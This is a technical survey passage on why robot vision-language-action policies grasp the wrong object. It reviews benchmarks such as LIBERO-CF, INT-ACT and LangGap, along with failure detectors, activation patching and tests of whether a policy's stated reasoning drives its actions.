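Three of these categories could contain referent errors. In an instruction adherence failure, the robot moves sensibly but selects the wrong object, relation or order. Perception misalignment is an error in visual grounding or depth, and a language grounding gap is a misinterpretation of an expression in the command.

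Instruction adherence describes what the robot did, while the other two categories describe why, but each failure could go into only one category. If the robot is told to put the sponge in the pot and puts a toy donut there instead, that is an instruction adherence failure. It would also count as perception misalignment if the network took the donut for the sponge, or as a language grounding gap if it misread "sponge". The 10% is therefore not the rate of wrong-object errors, and the sum of the three shares isn't either, because they include errors of depth, order and spatial relation.

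The annotators chose among the categories using the sequence of events, the gripper's contact state and the camera views. They looked for the first departure from an ideal trajectory. These records can show when the arm began to go wrong and where it went, but not how the network identified the donut. The reviewers who diagnosed the simulated kitchen robot could at least read its planner's requests.

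Knowing how a policy works sometimes rules out a cause that the video leaves open. One of the four policies, ACT, receives no instruction, since its developers train it from scratch for each task. If ACT grasps the wrong object, the cause can't be a misinterpreted instruction.

Comparing commands can also help. In the simulation, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) picked up the blue cube about 75% of the time when told only to pick it up, but about 35% of the time when told to put it on top of the red one. An inability to recognise blue cubes wouldn't explain that drop. As in the test with the tea bag and the pepper, the evidence comes from changing the instruction, so a video of one failed trial would not contain it.

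In one published case, a robot told to put the sponge in the pot carried out its dish-cleaning routine instead, which does look like a wrong goal. Zhang and colleagues blame habits learned from the training data. An entire routine is better evidence of a wrong goal than a single grasp, because a long series of movements fits the other task. Even so, a policy that mistook the scene for the dish-cleaning scene might behave the same way. The researchers acknowledge that many failures are hard to trace to a single root cause, and they call for better debugging tools and more interpretable models.

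A more cautious approach is to record only which physical stage is missing, as *PACE-Bench* (2026) does for several policies. Of 110 failures by OpenVLA, an older open-source VLA, 19 lacked the approach, 13 the contact and 24 the grasp, and 16 were unclassifiable. These labels don't explain what went wrong inside the network. They also don't record which object the arm went for, so an arm that headed for the wrong object could get the same label as one that moved off into empty space.

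### The text beside the video

Watching hundreds of failures takes time, so researchers have trained models to do it. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a VLM to check both plans and their execution. To check a plan, the VLM receives the user's instruction, the proposed list of subtasks and an image of the starting scene. To check execution, it receives the instruction, one subtask and images from before and after the robot attempted it.

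"Wrong object manipulated" appears in Guardian's scheme as both a planning failure and an execution failure. The images alone can't decide between them. Suppose the user asked for the marker and the robot picked up the screwdriver:

| Subtask text | What the robot did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| "pick up the screwdriver" | Picked up the screwdriver | Planning |
| "pick up the marker" | Picked up the screwdriver | Execution |

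The images could be identical in the two rows. Guardian's distinction between the categories depends on the subtask text, which comes from the planner of a modular system.

If an end-to-end policy writes no subtask, the only text to compare with the images is the user's instruction. If that instruction is treated as a single subtask, every wrong object would be an execution failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same division to policies including π0.5, but counts an inappropriate target as a planning failure. One of its examples is a robot that reaches for a basket when it should collect a cloth. The same grasp can therefore count as an execution failure or a planning failure, depending on the convention.

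Guardian detected 85% of the wrong-object cases in execution but only 63% of those in plans. Pacaud and colleagues could also investigate Guardian's own mistakes, because it writes out a description of the images and an analysis before it answers. Human annotators read 300 of these texts. Among the wrong answers, the first fault was an inaccurate description of the images in 68% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset, and faulty analysis of the description in the rest. The annotators could separate seeing from reasoning because there was something to read between the image and the answer. (They checked that the answers agreed with the written analysis, which doesn't prove that the analysis produced the answers.)

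### Competent behaviour that doesn't match the instruction

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on *semantic misalignment*, in which the robot does something meaningful but not what it was told to do, such as taking the wrong object or turning the right object the wrong way.

They built their examples from recordings of successful demonstrations. They kept the original instruction for half of the recordings and paired the other half with a different instruction for the same type of task. For example, a video of someone steering the robot to lift the blue block might be paired with the text "lift the red block". They then trained a VLM to judge whether the video and text matched, and added three small classifiers that use the model's internal activity at different depths. The final answer comes from a vote in which the VLM's output counts twice.

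On simulated recordings, the system was right 91% of the time with one camera view, compared with 68% for the best model that the team had not trained for the task. On real recordings, it scored 74% after further training on real examples, while Qwen2.5-VL, also not trained for the task, scored 75%. Since half the pairs matched, guessing would score 50%. The system also detected 89% of failures in a third collection, which was simulated and contained only failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

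The 74% would be a poor basis for counting referent errors on a working robot. The published precision and recall imply that the system caught about 79% of the mismatches in real recordings and wrongly rejected about 30% of the correct runs. Suppose a robot takes the wrong object in 50 of 1,000 runs and completes the other 950 correctly. At those rates, the detector would flag about 40 of the 50 errors and roughly 290 of the correct runs.

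A more accurate detector would count these failures better but still not explain them. The researchers made the mismatched training examples by pairing a correct demonstration of one task with the text of another, so nobody in them had misperceived anything or pursued the wrong goal. The detector therefore learns to recognize a mismatch, but its training labels don't distinguish one cause from another. Grislain and colleagues describe these errors as failures to ground language, which is reasonable as a broad description but doesn't identify the cause of the eggplant error.

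### Labels from repeated attempts

*Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned system for assigning responsibility for failures. The system divides a task into choosing a grasp and then carrying out the rest of the movement with that grasp fixed. Its attribution model receives the instruction, observations, the chosen grasp and a summary of events such as slips and collisions. It returns probabilities for three causes: the gripper held the object in a place unsuited to the task, the grasp was unstable, or the later planning or control was inadequate.

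The team bases the training labels on repeated trials as well as observation. They first separate out grasps that are clearly unsuited to the task. For each remaining grasp, they run the rest of the task repeatedly with small variations. If at least 80% of the attempts succeed, they attribute any failure to the later planning or control. If at most 20% succeed and the object slips or drops, they attribute the failure to an unstable grasp. They discard the cases in between or give them softer labels.

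None of the three causes covers mistaking which object the user meant. If the gripper held the screwdriver firmly when the user wanted the marker, every repeat would fail, but nothing would slip. Neither the rule for unstable grasps nor the rule for bad planning would apply. The case would have to count as an unsuitable grasp or go unlabelled.

The labels are still useful for repair. In simulation, improving both stages of a system based on π0.5 without attribution raised its average success by 5.6 percentage points, while adding attribution raised it by 19.5. But the team says the labels are not meant as ground truth about causes. The method also relies on a point between the two stages where an experimenter can hold the grasp constant and try again, and a policy that chooses its object and movement together has no such point.

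### How far the footage goes

Even identifying the object can be difficult when the picture is poor. In *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), two independent annotators agreed on which object was moving in only 59% of 864 short clips that a model had generated as forecasts of a robot's movements. Footage of a real bench is usually clearer, and several cameras rarely leave much doubt about what ended up in the gripper.

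Good footage can also rule out some of the five faults that might make a robot fetch a screwdriver instead of a marker. If the arm heads straight for the screwdriver and grips it cleanly, it didn't slip off the marker. If the two objects were half a metre apart, an error of a few centimetres in the marker's position wouldn't explain the result. The robot may still have misread a word, chosen the wrong target or mistaken the screwdriver for the marker, and all three faults can produce the same smooth movement. So video can show that the robot took the wrong object, and often that the grasp was competent, but rarely why the robot chose that object.

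## Experiments on end-to-end policies

Researchers can learn more about a wrong grasp from experiments than from video, because they can run a trained network repeatedly on inputs that differ in only one respect. They have changed the instruction, the objects on the table and the activity inside the network. One of their main findings is that in many tests the instruction hardly affected where the arm went, which fits neither a goal error nor a perception error.

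### Missing targets and nonsense instructions

Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which developers commonly fine-tune and test VLAs. Its four main suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects are shifted almost imperceptibly. Outside the Goal suite, each layout usually has only one task, so a policy could score well by recognising the scene and repeating the movement learned for it. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share a scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them.

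*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this shortcut by changing one thing at a time in the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When the researchers put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm went to the usual spot and closed on nothing. When they left the dressing in place and replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm followed nearly the same path as before.

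These demonstrations cover one task and don't measure failure rates. The team also tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 more systematically, with 50 episodes per task. The policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on standard LIBERO but nearly always failed once the team moved the objects or modified the tasks. The best result with moved objects was π0.5's 38% success rate on the Goal suite, where the other two scored zero.

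Zhou and colleagues classify the soup error and the empty grasp as visual hallucinations, and the response to nonsense as a failure to understand instructions. But a policy could produce all three by repeating a learned movement. It wouldn't have to mistake soup for salad dressing, and in the empty grasp there was no object to misidentify.

### New instructions in a familiar scene

A different but feasible instruction is a better test than a nonsense one, which has no right response. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes. They left the scenes unchanged and checked in the simulator that each new task was feasible for the robot. They then ran π0.5 for 20 episodes on each new task and each of the 40 original ones. It succeeded in 93.8% of the original episodes and 21.4% of the new ones.

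| What the new instruction changed | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| The place to put it | 13 | 0% |
| Which of several similar objects to pick up | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

Another model from the same family, π0-FAST, succeeded in only 2.7% of the new episodes. When the object was changed, success ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks, and Hou and Zhao think the policy did well where the new instruction happened to resemble something in its training. Their figures measure completed tasks, so a robot that dropped the right object counts as a failure, as does one that took the wrong object.

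*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the choice of object separately. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, with 50 trials each. The *grounding rate* is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object that the instruction names. The study also counted how often the gripper touched the object from the scene's original training task.

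| Policy | Touched the named object | Touched the training-task object | Completed the request | Completed the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

(OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements. A trial can count in both of the first two columns if the gripper touches both objects.) Given a new request in scenes it had already encountered, π0.5 completed the old task more than four times as often as the new one, so it acted competently but on the wrong thing.

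The researchers then removed the training-task object from the scenes in one suite. Averaged over the three policies, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. So the presence of that object caused many of the errors. As with taking the screwdriver off the workbench, this doesn't show whether the policy had mistaken the object for the named one. A trial with no instruction is more informative, because the policy has no word to misread and no named object to look for. In that condition, π0.5's grasps still clustered around the training-task object.

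A test on a real arm gave a similar result. Fang, Feng and colleagues put three identical white cups in a row and trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one for each of the others. The robot picked up the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one.

### Errors with an unused instruction

In the earlier model of the label swap, Robot A mislabels objects and Robot B sets the wrong target, but both respond to the instruction. The LIBERO experiments suggest a third robot, C, which does whatever training associated with the scene. Suppose C learned on a bench where the task was always to fetch the screwdriver:

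| Instruction | Robots A and B pick | Robot C picks |
|---|---|---|
| fetch the marker | screwdriver | screwdriver |
| fetch the screwdriver | marker | screwdriver |
| fetch the sponge | sponge | screwdriver |

A video of the first request would look the same for all three. Further requests distinguish C from A and B, but not A from B. Changing the instruction can therefore show that the words had little or no influence on the choice of object, a fault that watching one failure can't reveal.

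C's error is harder to classify. It might be a goal error, but C might also recognise only the bench as a whole and move to a familiar position, without identifying the screwdriver or the marker. It isn't a perception error in the usual sense either, because C isn't looking for a marker. Under the definitions of goal misgeneralization, someone could describe C's goal as "do the usual task for this bench", but that description could mislead anyone trying to repair the robot. C may need training scenes in which different instructions lead to different movements more than it needs better images or clearer words.

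Real policies are less extreme than C. Two teams ran π0.5 on standard LIBERO tasks with no instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues found that it succeeded 57% of the time on the Object suite and 10% on the Goal suite. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, measured 32% and 6%. The teams' Object results differ widely, but with an instruction the policy succeeds more than 90% of the time on both suites, so the words clearly matter. They matter most in the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't determine the task. But the policy doesn't necessarily use the whole instruction. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

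### Policies that approach the right object

An earlier benchmark seems to contradict these results. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced INT-ACT, a suite of 50 simulated tasks, and found that most policies built on a VLM approached the correct object 80% to 100% of the time in most categories, but often failed at the steps that followed. The paper calls this an "intention-action gap" and concludes that VLMs give policies a general sense of what to do but not the ability to do it reliably.

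Their *intention correct rate* is the share of episodes in which the gripper comes within 5 cm of the object it should pick up in at least one frame. The columns below show this rate in the original scenes and three harder versions, along with success in the original scenes.

| Policy | Original: success | Original: approach | Extra objects | Indirect wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 47.6% | 99.0% | 82.9% | 89.5% | 38.9% |
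| π0, robot training from scratch | 68.1% | 100% | 84.7% | 93.7% | 55.0% |
| Magma | 29.2% | 96.5% | 83.6% | 87.1% | 55.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 39.6% | 100% | 61.8% | 90.5% | 50.8% |

The measure is lenient, since a gripper that passes over the marker on its way to the screwdriver would count as having the correct intention. More importantly, the original scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it, so a policy that ignored the instruction and went to the one loose object would score close to 100%. High scores in these scenes show that a policy can find and reach an object, but they are weak evidence that it used the object's name to choose it.

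Competing objects make the test harder, especially when the wording is also indirect. In one case study, the instruction called a carrot the rabbit's favourite vegetable. With that wording alone, or with extra objects alone, the policies almost never moved a wrong object. When the scene also contained a toy bunny, wrong-object attempts rose sharply, most of all for the fine-tuned π0. In another case, when the researchers placed an orange near a carton of orange juice, every policy often went for the wrong object.

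The two benchmarks' results therefore conflict less than they appear to. The same base model, π0, approached the correct object in 99% of INT-ACT's original episodes but touched the named object in only 6% of trials in LIBERO-CF's Object suite. Contact is a stricter criterion than coming within 5 cm, but that can't explain such a large difference. The scenes also differ. LIBERO-CF's include a competing object, which the policy has practised picking up in that same scene. INT-ACT's policies mostly learned from BridgeV2, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and were then tested in simulated scenes that often contained unfamiliar objects, so they probably had no single practised movement to repeat.

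Changing either test to resemble the other brings the results closer together. When Fang, Feng and colleagues removed the practised object, π0's contact with the named object rose from 71% to 93% in the suite they modified. When Fang, Zhang and colleagues added competing objects and indirect wording, approach rates fell to between 39% and 56%.

INT-ACT also gives some evidence about where the carrot errors arise. π0 starts from a VLM called PaliGemma. INT-ACT showed PaliGemma the first image of the scene with the carrot and the bunny and asked about the indirect phrase, and PaliGemma correctly identified the carrot. INT-ACT concludes that training on robot actions damages this ability. That is possible, but the paper tested the model only before that training. The trained policy might still be able to identify the carrot but not use that knowledge when it moves the arm.

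### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

This possibility matters for Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the model to still have the capabilities needed for the intended goal. Their provisional test for those capabilities is whether developers can quickly tune the model to do the task.

Hou and Zhao's retraining results show a weakness in that test, since quick tuning may not mean that the policy already had the capability. After they fine-tuned π0.5 on 56 demonstrations of one new task, its success on that task rose from under 4% to 90%. A policy that trains on only one task can succeed without using the instruction, and Hou and Zhao attribute the 90% to memorisation. When they trained the policy on five new tasks and one original task together, it reached only 28% on the new ones. Adding the rest of the original tasks reduced this to 4%. The single-task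 result shows that the policy could learn the movement easily, but not that it could already use the word to choose the object.

Fang, Feng and colleagues tried to recover the right target without retraining the policy. Their method, *Counterfactual Action Guidance*, compares the policy's predicted movement with the movement that a policy without an instruction would make, and exaggerates the difference:

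$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Here $a_{\text{cond}}$ is the action chunk the policy predicts with the instruction, $a_{\text{uncond}}$ is the chunk it predicts from the images without the instruction, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the instruction influences the movement. The formula gives the policy's ordinary movement when $\omega = 1$, and the instruction has no effect when $\omega = 0$.

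In an invented example, the screwdriver is to the left of the gripper and the marker is to the right. Without an instruction, the policy would move the gripper 6 cm to the left. With the instruction "fetch the marker", it would move it 1 cm to the left. The instruction shifts the movement 5 cm to the right, which is not enough to send the gripper towards the marker. With $\omega = 1.5$, the value the team used for π0 and π0.5, the movement becomes −6 + 1.5 × 5 = 1.5, so the gripper moves 1.5 cm to the right, towards the marker.

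Two methods produce the movement without an instruction. The *training-free* version runs the same network again with the instruction removed. The other version uses a separate network trained on images and actions alone. Neither version changes the policy's own weights.

| Policy | Touched the named object: no guidance | Training-free | Separate network | Completed the request: no guidance | Training-free | Separate network |
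|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 31.9% | 37.3% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 40.5% | 46.3% | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |

The training-free gains are smaller but better evidence about the original policy. If the instruction had no effect on the network, its predictions with and without the instruction would be the same, and no value of $\omega$ would change the movement. So π0.5's improvement suggests that the instruction was already pushing the arm towards the right object, but too weakly to overcome the habitual movement. Gains from using the separate network are harder to interpret, because subtracting its prediction pushes the arm away from the habitual movement even if the instruction contributes nothing. In a scene with few objects, that alone may sometimes be enough for the arm to touch the right one.

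This seems to satisfy Shah and colleagues' condition in some trials. Recovering the target with unchanged weights is stronger evidence than recovering it after quick retraining, because the guidance supplies no new knowledge about which object the word refers to. But π0.5 missed the named object in 69% of trials without guidance and in about 60% with the training-free version, a net recovery of about one miss in seven. If the intended goal is to complete the request, the evidence is weaker, since success rose by less than 4 percentage points. Guidance also reduced completion of the old training task by 17 points, so it often disrupted the habit without producing the requested behaviour.

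In the remaining failures, the network may have lacked the capability, or the guidance may have been too crude to bring it out. Fang, Feng and colleagues say that their method works best when the policy already has the necessary perception and movement skills, and that it can't create a missing skill.

Their clearest case comes from the real arm. When they asked π0.5 for a mustard bottle, it went to the mustard in 6 of 10 trials and to a roll of tape, the object it had practised with, in 3. With guidance from the separate network, it went to the mustard in all 10. Since π0.5 could find the mustard every time under guidance, it probably hadn't mistaken the tape for it. The robot seems to have been capable of the task but competently pursued the wrong object. The case of the Coke and Fanta cans is less clear because the cans have the same shape, so the error could have been partly perceptual,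 and guidance could have corrected it by amplifying a faint visual distinction between them.

### Restoring one layer at a time

Researchers can also intervene inside the network. *Activation patching* resembles oracle replacement in a pipeline, except that the experimenter replaces a layer's internal activity instead of a readable output. It takes three runs. The experimenter first runs the network with the original instruction and saves the activity of each layer, then runs it again on the same images with a corrupted instruction. In the third run, the instruction is still the corrupted one, but the experimenter overwrites one layer's activity with the saved activity from the first run. If $\tilde h_\ell$ is the activity of layer $\ell$ in the corrupted run and $h_\ell$ is the saved activity, the effect of restoring that layer is

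$$\Delta_\ell = \mathcal{M}(\tilde h_\ell \to h_\ell) - \mathcal{M}(\tilde h_\ell),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is some measure of the output and the arrow marks the replacement. If $\mathcal{M}$ is an error that rises from 0.10 to 0.30 when someone corrupts the instruction, and restoring layer 5 brings it down to 0.18, then layer 5 has an effect of −0.12. Restoring that one layer has undone 60% of the damage.

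Wulff and Cangelosi used this method on the action-producing parts of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and corrupted the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("left" for "right"), naming objects that weren't in the scene, and deleting the text. Their $\mathcal{M}$ measures how far the network's prediction is from the movement in the demonstration.

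Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to missing text, but much less to the name of an absent object. In GR00T, naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. This agrees with the LIBERO-PRO demonstrations, since a noun that should make the task impossible hardly affected the movement.

The effects also appeared in different layers. In GR00T, language mattered mainly in roughly the first ten of 32 layers, in a repeating pattern that follows the layers where the model takes in information from its VLM. In π0.5, the effects were strongest in the earliest layers and some later ones.

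The map for π0.5 is less reliable. Patching every layer separately requires many runs, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used a faster approximation, *attribution patching*:

$$\Delta_\ell \approx (h_\ell - \tilde h_\ell)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\tilde h_\ell}\mathcal{M}$$

This approximation multiplies the change in a layer's activity by the sensitivity of $\mathcal{M}$ to small changes in that activity. It works well if the response is close to linear. On selected layers, its results agreed closely with actual patching for GR00T (a correlation of 0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods disagreed about the sign of the effect. The direct patching still supports the broad finding that early layers matter, but it covered only some of π0.5's layers.

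Even a perfect map would show only where the instruction affects the action, "not whether it is interpreted correctly", as Wulff and Cangelosi say of their experiments. Suppose that the demonstration goes to the left plate and they change the instruction to "the right plate". A policy that interprets the new instruction correctly will predict a movement towards the right plate, away from the demonstration. But the prediction of a policy that the change merely disrupts will also move away from the demonstration, so both policies would show a large effect of language. To distinguish these cases, the researchers suggest letting the robot act on the changed instructions or comparing its predictions with correct movements for them.

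The restored activity isn't necessarily correct, either, because it is whatever the network computed under the original instruction. If π0.5 reaches for the screwdriver even when the instruction is clear, the saved activity comes from a failed run, and restoring it will reproduce the error.

### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with more than 420,000 episodes on five VLAs and one policy that receives no instruction. In one experiment, they recorded a policy's internal activity during task A and inserted it at every step while the policy faced a different scene with the instruction for task B:

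$$\mathbf{H}_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow \mathbf{H}_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

Here $\mathbf{H}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activity of layer $\ell$ at time $t$. π0.5's movements resembled those from task A more than those from task B in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. If this activity represented something like "pick up the cup", the arm might instead have reached the cup in its new position.

They repeated the experiment on a real arm, using activity recorded while it put a soft toy in a bowl or stacked blocks. After they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. If another block was there, it picked up that block. The experimenters caused these referent errors by inserting the recorded activity, so the errors didn't come from a misread word or a misidentified object. On video, the grasp might look like any other wrong choice.

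Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy learns movements tied to fixed positions in its workspace, but the experiment gives only limited support for this. They inserted the activity into the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, which left very little of the network to process the new image. The intervention is therefore close to replacing the output, which would make the arm repeat the old movement however the policy normally chooses its target. Without the inserted activity, the same real arm went to the displaced object, so it could adjust to the object's position. The result does show that the network has turned the task into a path through space by the final layers, but not where a wrong choice of object would arise in an ordinary run.

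The results for other models are also less clear. Activity from task A dominated in 52% of episodes with SmolVLA and 57% with GR00T N1.5. The measure compares the arm's movement with two alternatives, and random activity of the same strength produced a rate of about 46% in π0.5. Rates near 50% could therefore mean that the arm repeated task A in about half of the episodes, or that its movement resembled neither task.

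Another of the team's experiments is more useful for finding where the network selects a task, because it intervenes earlier and the rest of the network can still use the image. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then edited one layer in the part of the network that comes from the VLM, using the average difference between that layer's activity under the true instruction and under the filler. The table shows how often each policy completed the chosen task.

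| Policy | Filler only | True instruction | Filler plus edit | Filler plus random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12/150 | 139/150 | 113/150 | 6/150 |
| SmolVLA | 0/50 | 46/50 | 26/50 | 0/150 |
| X-VLA | 2/90 | 86/90 | 50/90 | 3/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3/100 | 91/100 | 93/100 | 10/100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6/30 | 30/30 | 8/30 | 6/30 |

In four of the five models, a single edit largely or partly replaced the instruction. An edit taken from another task almost never worked. In π0.5, edits succeeded at layers 2 and 5, while earlier attempts at layers 9 and 13 failed. The instruction therefore seems to affect the choice of task in the early layers. Edits had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images and words in one stack of layers without a separate VLM part.

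This is good evidence about where task information enters, but it doesn't show what that information represents. The edit might represent "the salad dressing" or "the movement that goes with this sentence in this scene". Grant and colleagues calculated it from runs with the true instruction in the same scene, and they point out that it restores a task the policy can already do. They didn't test whether it could override a competing instruction. If a robot always brings the screwdriver, an engineer has no successful marker runs from which to calculate such an edit.

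They also trained simple classifiers on the late layers' activity, which identified the prompt category with more than 99% accuracy. In an earlier abstract of the same study, which covered three models, they took similar results to mean that the language pathway is "read but not used". In the full paper, they conclude more cautiously that four of the five VLAs give language less weight than vision when the scene is enough to identify the task. Even "read" may be too strong, because a classifier that can tell a normal instruction from an empty one shows that the two produce different activity in the network, not that the network has connected "marker" to the object on the bench.

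### Assigning a job to a layer

Researchers can measure how much layer 5 of an end-to-end policy influenced an error, but they can't say that the layer made an error until they can state what it should have contained. People have agreed on what a detector should box, so they can tell when it is wrong. They have no such standard for layer 5, because training adjusted all the layers together to produce better movements, without specifying what any one of them should contain when someone asks for a marker.

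Grant and colleagues propose a rough division in which the VLM part selects the task and the action expert produces the movement. Some of their results fit this. In SmolVLA, inserting activity from another task into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while inserting it into the VLM part made the arm stall. A clean division would let an engineer treat the policy as a two-component pipeline, but the division isn't complete. In π0.5, a classifier could identify the task from activity in either part, with accuracy of up to 76% for the VLM part and up to 66% for the action expert.

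Even a clean division of the network wouldn't separate goal errors from perception errors, because the VLM processes both the camera images and the instruction. The fault would be in the VLM whether it misidentified the screwdriver as a marker or identified both objects correctly but gave too little weight to the word "marker".

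## Policies that name their target before acting

Some policies name the object they will handle before they act, which gives engineers an intermediate output to check between the image and the movement. For example, π0.5 generates subtasks such as "pick up the marker". *Embodied chain-of-thought* is the text or boxes that a policy generates about its target and next step before it acts. Suppose a robot is asked for the marker, but the text names the screwdriver and the arm fetches the screwdriver. This is stronger evidence that the policy chose the wrong target if the text has high *faithfulness*, the degree to which the stated target drives the arm.

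### Can the arm ignore the stated target?

How much the named target constrains the robot's movement depends on what else reaches the part of the network that produces movement. DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters, writes a short paragraph about the scene and the next step, then produces ten movements at once. It can use the camera images, the user's instruction and its own text while producing them, so it need not use the text. π0.5 has more restricted inputs, because its actions depend on the images and the subtask but not on the original instruction. It could still repeat a movement it associates with a familiar-looking bench, as Robot C did.

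Other systems divide the work between two models. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these. In one, Hi Robot, a VLM writes subtask commands and a separate VLA carries them out. An engineer can easily log or replace these commands. But the VLA still receives the full camera images, so it can fail to follow a command in the same way as π0.5.

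In Vo and colleagues' system, OBEYED-VLA, a VLM selects the regions of each camera view that matter for the instruction. The system masks the other objects, converts what remains into depth images and passes those to the VLA. This mostly prevents the VLA from choosing a different object itself. If only the marker is left in the picture, the arm is unlikely to pick up the screwdriver. If it does, the saved mask will normally show that the VLM selected the screwdriver. When the researchers put a single object on the table and asked for a different one, the ordinary VLAs π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 still picked up the object, often more than 75% of the time.

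### Changing the text and watching the arm

To test faithfulness directly, an experimenter can change the stated target, keep everything else the same and see where the arm goes. Suppose the user asks for the marker and the policy writes "pick up the marker". The experimenter changes that text to "pick up the screwdriver" and leaves the images and the user's instruction alone. The policy is following the text if the arm now goes to the screwdriver, and is getting its target from somewhere else if the arm still goes to the marker.

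In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) ran a version of this test on DeepThinkVLA. They first checked that inserting text didn't itself disturb the arm. Re-inserting the policy's own words changed each component of the movement by at most 0.024, while swapping the object names produced changes of up to 0.126. They checked this at only one moment.

They then altered the text in several ways across 40 LIBERO tasks. Shuffling the sentences or reversing the spatial terms ("left" became "right", "top" became "bottom") made almost no difference. Replacing each object's name with another object's name lowered success by 8 percentage points overall, and by 19 points on the Goal suite, where only the words show which of ten tasks to do.

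So the policy uses the names, but replacing the whole reasoning text with random tokens did nearly as much damage as wrong names, lowering success on the Goal suite by about 16 points. Much of the harm from a wrong name may therefore come from losing the right one, rather than from the arm going after the wrong object. Even with random tokens, the policy completed 80% of the Goal episodes, presumably by relying on the images and the instruction.

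DeepThinkVLA's insensitivity to spatial terms makes it harder to tell goal errors from perception errors. Its text gives an object's name and location, as in "the wine bottle (center)", which roughly correspond to a pipeline's phrase and box. The arm responds to the name but hardly at all to the location. If the text places the marker where the screwdriver lies, the model probably mislocated the marker when it wrote the text, but this is weak evidence that the same mistake guided the arm.

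In a later round on the Goal suite, Trinh and colleagues varied the instruction and the text separately:

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, based on the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Correct text inserted | 59.3% |

Inserting the correct text recovered 48 of the 86 points lost to the swapped instruction. The researchers had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points, but it was 38, and they report the prediction as falsified. The text strongly influences the arm but doesn't fully override a conflicting instruction.

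These figures count completed tasks, so they don't show where the arm went in the failures. The only evidence of where it went comes from five filmed runs of "turn on the stove" with altered text. In three of them, the text named something that wasn't in the scene (a basket, a moka pot or milk), and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot acted on the cream cheese instead of the stove. Five runs of one task can only suggest that the text redirects the arm when the named object is present, but this is plausible because the arm can't go to an object that isn't there. Trinh and colleagues mostly swapped in the names of absent objects, so the success rates may understate how easily the text can redirect the arm.

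One of their results is hard to reconcile with this. When they had a language model rewrite the text plausibly but with the wrong target, success fell by only half a point. They suggest that the rewrites did little harm because the new text still mentioned objects in the scene. But the filmed runs suggest that naming a wrong object should be most misleading when that object is on the table. Perhaps many rewrites left the true target's name in place. A cleaner test would substitute only objects on the table and record which one the gripper touches.

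### Why agreement proves less

It is much easier to check whether a policy's words match its movements than to alter the words. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain why a match is weaker evidence. They study driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then plot a path. They call such a model *mechanistically faithful* if overwriting a step in the text changes the path accordingly, with no other route from the camera to the path. For the last step, the named manoeuvre $z$, this means

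$$p(a \mid do(z = z'),\, o) = p(a \mid z').$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ is the observation, and $do(z=z')$ means that someone has overwritten the manoeuvre with $z'$. The right-hand side omits the observation because it should have no further effect on the action once the manoeuvre is fixed.

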